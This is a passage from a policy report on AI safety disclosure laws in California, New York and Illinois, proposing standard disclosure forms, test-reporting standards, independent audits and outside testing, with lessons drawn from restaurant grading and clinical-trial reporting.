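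The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, both of which represent technology companies, opposed SB 53. Three other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, said they would oppose it unless legislators changed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that some of these groups may not have updated their positions after the final amendments. In 2025, Trump signed an executive order that aimed to block state AI safety laws. An order alone can't cancel a state law, but SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so an act of Congress could end the duties it imposes.

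Lawyers disagree about the common complaint that companies will have to follow a different law in every state. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice. The second view is more convincing for publication requirements, because the thresholds match, the required summaries are nearly identical, and one system card can satisfy all three states. The laws differ more on incident deadlines, registration and audits, but a company that reports an incident within 72 hours would normally meet California's deadline too.

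The cost of publishing is also a weak objection for the largest companies, most of which already write system cards. Cost is a stronger objection to audits, which require outside experts and access to confidential material. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a shift from transparency to verification. An auditor adds expense and some risk of leaks even if a company's summaries are accurate, but may be the only person outside the company who finds out if they are selective.

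Legislators have mostly answered these objections by weakening their bills. California dropped a plan to require audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York reduced its penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It had already removed third-party audits from an earlier version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. These concessions probably helped the laws pass, but they also caused several of today's gaps. Illinois then required the audits that both states had dropped.

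## Which disclosure practices would make undocumented systems assessable?

A developer can obey the law and still leave outsiders unable to tell whether it skipped a safety test or withheld the result. The easiest remedy is to require developers to complete a short public form for each major model. They would have to answer every item, but could answer "not tested" if they gave a reason.

### A form with no blanks

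*AI Transparency Atlas* proposes a core of 20 to 30 fields in a machine-readable format. Current documents are hard to compare because developers organise them differently. The study found 947 different section names in the model cards it examined, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. With fixed fields, anyone could list in seconds the models that have no biology result. The study also used language models to check how complete the public documentation of 50 models was, for less than $3 in total. At that rate, checking all 857 models in SemiAnalysis's count would cost about $50.

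Someone other than the developers should choose the questions they answer in their disclosures. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, draw this lesson from social media companies, which chose the figures for their own transparency reports and could leave out unflattering ones. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which specifies more of what platforms must report, X reported having at most two content moderators for each of several languages, including Dutch and Polish, and more than 2,000 for English. Companies can also cut back on voluntary reporting. By 2021, 88 technology companies had published transparency reports, but new voluntary reporting by the major platforms has since declined steeply.

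If a developer answers "not tested" about its model's hacking ability instead of saying nothing, it makes a claim that a leaked document or a former employee could later prove false. The reason for not testing matters too. Readers can check a reason like "the model failed a much easier test", but they usually can't check "not relevant to this product".

A developer that fears a bad result could enter "not tested" everywhere on the form. The form can't prevent that, so regulators would have to make a few tests compulsory for models near a dangerous level of ability. Still, a buyer who sees a page of "not tested" knows not to assume that the developer has private evidence of safety.

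Companies may also respond with boilerplate. Fields that require a number, a date or a name make this harder, because a company can't answer "How many questions did the biosecurity test contain?" with "We take biosecurity seriously." A short form also limits the cost. Bommasani and colleagues report that social media companies needed substantial internal systems to produce their figures, and that critics wondered whether the money would have been better spent on reducing harm. A small laboratory that has run no safety tests could complete a ten-item form in an afternoon.

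### The form filled in for Kimi K3

The table below uses Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 as an example of what the form would add. The middle column contains facts from announcements and outside tests, and the last column lists what Moonshot would have to supply. Moonshot could copy anything it has already published elsewhere into the form.

| Item | Known from announcements and outside tests | What Moonshot would have to state |
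|---|---|---|
| Version and release | Service opened on 16 July 2026; weights due by 27 July | Whether the service and the weights are the same version |
| Changes since the last tested version | CAISI tested an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in December 2025 | Which version Moonshot last tested, and what has changed |
| Cyberattacks | 32% on ExploitBench; one complete network attack in ten attempts | Its own results, or why it did not test |
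| Biological and chemical weapons | Agarwal tested knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses | Whether it tested for help with weapons, or why not |
| Loss of control | Agarwal tested honesty, a small part of the subject | Its own results, or why it did not test |
| Elicitation | Partly known for the government tests | The tools, budget and number of attempts in its own tests |
| Safeguards | A filter on Moonshot's service; no filter on the other copy that Agarwal tested | What the filter blocks, and how often it fails |
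| Outside evaluators | UK AISI, CAISI and Agarwal, all after the service opened | Whether anyone tested the model earlier |
| Use inside the company | Nothing | What staff let the model do before release |
| Incidents | Nothing | How many runs it searched, and what it found |

Outsiders can enter something for eight of the ten items, but they have strong evidence on only one dangerous capability, cyberattacks. Moonshot's most useful new answer would probably be on biological weapons. If it wrote "not tested", a public institute would know which test to run first. If it said it had run a test, buyers could ask for the result.

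### Release day and later versions

Requiring the form by release day would prevent cards from arriving weeks late. It could also delay the launch, or lead to a rushed analysis if the company refuses to delay. A company could avoid the rule by calling its launch a "preview", so the deadline should be the first day anyone outside the company can use the model for ordinary work.

The developer of an open-weight model should publish the form before the weights. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights up to 11 days after opening its service. If it had published a form on the first day, outsiders could have used that time to check the most worrying answers while Moonshot could still withhold the weights.

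Models also change after release, and *AI Transparency Atlas* notes that even major updates rarely lead to new documentation. A statement of changes would help assessors use evidence from an earlier version or a sibling model. In it, the developer would name the last version it tested, list any changes since then to the weights, tools, computing effort or filters, and explain why the old results still apply.

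Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose a continuously updated card that gives each corrected safety flaw its own identifier, as the software industry already does for security flaws. A business could then check whether its version of the system includes a particular correction.

Each statement takes little work, but developers would have to write many. DeepSeek, for example, replaced V4.1-Flash after 37 days. Developers could most easily evade the rule by calling every update minor. A developer could make the claim that an update is minor more credible by rerunning a short, fixed set of safety tests after each update and publishing the differences.

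### Reporting how a test was done

A form can record a result but has little room for the method. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) offers a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed with advice from 23 experts. It has 28 criteria and a three-page template. Under it, developers should state, among other things, the exact model version tested, the number of questions, which safeguards were on, how testers elicited the model's abilities, how human experts scored, and what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

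Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed of spring 2025. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, but they sent their judgements to the companies for comment before finalising them.

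The best-reported test for o3 at least partly met only 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. The best for Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and the best for Gemini met 5 of 19. Every report failed to meet the same seven criteria, which included giving a sample question and describing the elicitation in full.

Missing details can change how a reader understands a result. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, which showed that it had improved. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of those comparisons is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the test.

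OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. In a harder version, where the model has to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could easily have concluded that o3 was no better at virology. The test's makers recommended the harder version only after OpenAI had published, but OpenAI could still have warned readers that the easier version might hide progress.

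Following STREAM takes little extra effort if the developer has already run the tests, since much of the task is writing down what its staff did. But STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could describe a weak test perfectly, or leave out the test that went badly and document the others in full. The standard therefore works best with a form that sets in advance which subjects the developer reports on. Version 1 also leaves out studies of how much a model helps human users, which are often more informative about real misuse than a set of questions.

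### Dangerous details and trade secrets

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave dangerous details of a biology test out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. A sample question can still be useful with the dangerous part removed, because readers can see whether the model had to recall a fact or plan an experiment.

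Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason to withhold most items, because the date of a test, the version tested and the number of attempts reveal very little to a competitor. Training data and elicitation software are more sensitive, but a developer could describe them in a confidential report to a regulator.

Confidential reports are also the most practical way to cover models that only a company's own staff use. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* (2026) offers companies a single standard for such reports, intended to satisfy three sets of rules, including the EU's Code of Practice. Writing one report instead of three would cost less.

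However, a confidential report doesn't help ordinary assessors unless there is also a public summary. The summary should at least name the model, list the subjects tested, and say whether any result crossed a threshold and whether the regulator still has unanswered questions. The regulator should write it, since a company could choose the most flattering sentences from its own report. To do this, the regulator needs enough expert staff to read the full report. Without them, companies can submit weak reports with little risk that anyone will notice.

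### Independent audits

Audits are the strongest remedy for selective reporting. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes regular audits that use evidence such as training records, staff interviews and access to the model's internals. Some contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and might gain business from the proposal, but it draws on long experience in other industries.

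Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly examine one system. At the second, they see more private information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They count a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best, so the leading Chinese models would probably qualify.

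Audits are expensive and involve some risk of leaks, though companies already manage similar risks with financial auditors and potential buyers. The harder problem is that the company usually pays the auditor, and can look for a lenient one or limit the audit's scope. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and a body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation.

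Audits also go out of date. Concordia published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro about three months after the release of the version it tested, and DeepSeek can replace a model faster than that. Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire when the facts behind them change. Auditors would examine at regular intervals what changes slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, and would review a system again after a new release or a serious incident. An annual audit alone would be better for assessing a company's security practices than for assessing its current model.

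### Access and protection for outside testers

Some developers already let outsiders test a model before its release. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way, and published a report on GPT-5.5 separately from the company. SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard on independence and transparency from the AI Evaluator Forum. Early access can let evaluators produce evidence by release day and, if the developer agrees, test the model with its safeguards off. It also takes up the developer's staff time and creates a risk of leaks.

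A developer can make early access almost worthless by choosing a friendly tester, allowing only a few days, or keeping a veto over the report. Testers should therefore publish the terms along with the results, including how long they had, which version they used and who could block publication.

People who test a product without an invitation need legal protection because trying to break its safeguards can look like an attack. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors" that protect good-faith researchers who follow established practices. Without that condition, criminals could claim to be doing research. In the United States, researchers also want an exemption from copyright law's restrictions on breaking digital locks. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), the next official proceeding on exemptions opens in October 2027, so any relief from it is at least a year away.

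Testers also need somewhere to report what they find. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. A person who found a flaw affecting several companies' models usually had to report it to each company separately. The paper presents FLARE-AI, a single form with six required fields, designed to work with the existing systems by sending the same report to several developers and public databases. The form would help reports reach people who can fix the flaws, though developers could still ignore them.

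When a developer offers no access, a standing team could test its model soon after release, as the researchers who criticised the GPT-5.4 Pro launch recommended. This would supply some of the tests the developer never ran or published. If each test cost $6,000, as the researchers' accidental run of GPT-5.2 Pro did, ten tests on each of 20 models a year would cost $1.2 million in computing, a small sum for a government or a large foundation.

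The team should choose models by a rule that it publishes in advance. For example, it could test every model within two weeks of the model entering the top five on an index of open-weight models. Such a rule would have covered Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which the best-known evaluations missed. Developers might train on the team's tests or treat its accounts differently, so the team would need private questions and some anonymous accounts.

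### What mandates have achieved in other fields

The best-known evidence that a simple disclosure rule can improve safety comes from restaurants. Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years, but in January 1998 it began issuing letter grades for them to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), studied inspections and revenue at 13,544 restaurants, along with hospital admissions across California. Inspection scores rose by about 5%. Scores had not affected revenue before the change, but afterwards restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%, which suggested that the higher scores reflected cleaner kitchens and not just more generous inspectors.

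Later evidence has weakened the hospital result. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009. It found that a major salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began, and that cases were already falling when they were introduced. It also applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, and found nearly the same apparent effect.

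Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that illness in Los Angeles still fell compared with central and northern California, but conceded that it did not fall significantly compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) questioned whether one county's grades could have cut illness by 20% across the region at once. The outbreak is the simpler explanation. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue.

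There is some evidence that restaurant letter grades reduced illness in New York City. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a study that found the city's salmonella rate fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state after grading began. Other changes in the city could have contributed.

Restaurant grades also differ from system cards in that an inspector decides the grade. Los Angeles County needed about 75,000 inspections in 2003 to support its grades, according to the Transparency Policy Project. New York City set aside $3.2 million to introduce grading, which raised its food safety budget by roughly 19%. A rule that lets AI developers grade themselves would be much cheaper, but restaurant grading offers little evidence about whether it would work. Leslie also warned that companies may change their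 behaviour to suit even poor criteria, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005).

Clinical trials are a closer comparison, since the organisation that runs a trial also reports its result. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of certain trials to post results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completion. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials behind new approvals of neuropsychiatric drugs. Sponsors had posted results for 10 of the 101 trials that predated the law's requirements, and for all 41 trials subject to them. Before the law, 17 of 29 trials without a positive result went unpublished or were published with a misleading interpretation, compared with one in six afterwards.

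Compliance is worse across trials as a whole. An FDA analysis found that 29.6% of eligible studies had no results (Clinical Leader, 2026), counting only studies the agency considered "highly likely" to be covered (Foley & Lardner, *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement*). The FDA can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million for a year's delay. But on 30 March it asked more than 2,200 companies and researchers to comply voluntarily for over 3,000 trials (FDA, 2026).

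Even a weakly enforced duty to report results seems to help. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found summary results on the website for 46% of the trials it examined, compared with 77% in earlier research on trials under federal mandates. The two groups differ in other ways, so the law may not explain the whole gap. The perfect record for approved drugs suggests that it works better to attach the duty to something the company wants. Drug companies need the FDA's approval, and AI developers want government contracts and places on the large cloud platforms.

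### Developers abroad

The trial law also shows that a national duty may have little effect on studies run in other countries. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* counted 1,468 trials that were overdue and had no results on the American website in October 2020. Only four appeared to fall under the US law, but the true number was probably higher because that count left out older trials that a court had recently brought under the law.

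A disclosure law for AI would be similarly hard to enforce against a developer with no local office or assets. The table shows how far each practice could apply to such a developer.

| Practice | Reach over a developer with no local presence |
|---|---|
| Mandatory form, release-day deadline, statement of changes, reporting standard | Weak, because the law may apply but penalties are hard to collect |
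| Confidential report to a regulator | Weak, for the same reason |
| Independent audit or early access | Only if the developer agrees, as DeepSeek did with Concordia's evaluation |
| Legal protection for testers | Protects local testers, whoever made the model |
| Standing test team | Strong for open weights; limited to customer access for closed models |
| Conditions set by hosts and buyers | Strong while the developer or host wants the business |

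Cloud hosts and large buyers can therefore do what a foreign regulator often can't. An American host could refuse to list a Chinese model until someone completes the form, and could require a test of any critical item marked "not tested". If the developer didn't answer, the host could pay for the missing tests or accept results from a public institute. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their own purchases, with the strictest rules for uses such as health and defence. They also want governments to require suppliers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks, which would give insurers a reason to ask for evidence.

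Hosts lose some business by imposing these conditions, and a developer can move to a less demanding host. The conditions could also burden hobbyists. Sidhpurwala and colleagues note that Hugging Face held more than 1.7 million models by mid-2025, and that over half of its repositories had incomplete documentation. A host could exempt most hobbyist models with a simple screening test.

Hosts and buyers cannot control someone who downloads the weights and runs a private copy. An outside test of a foreign open-weight model is therefore most useful after the service opens but before the weights are released, if the developer leaves a gap between the two. During that gap, testers need only a customer account, and the developer can still decide not to release the weights.
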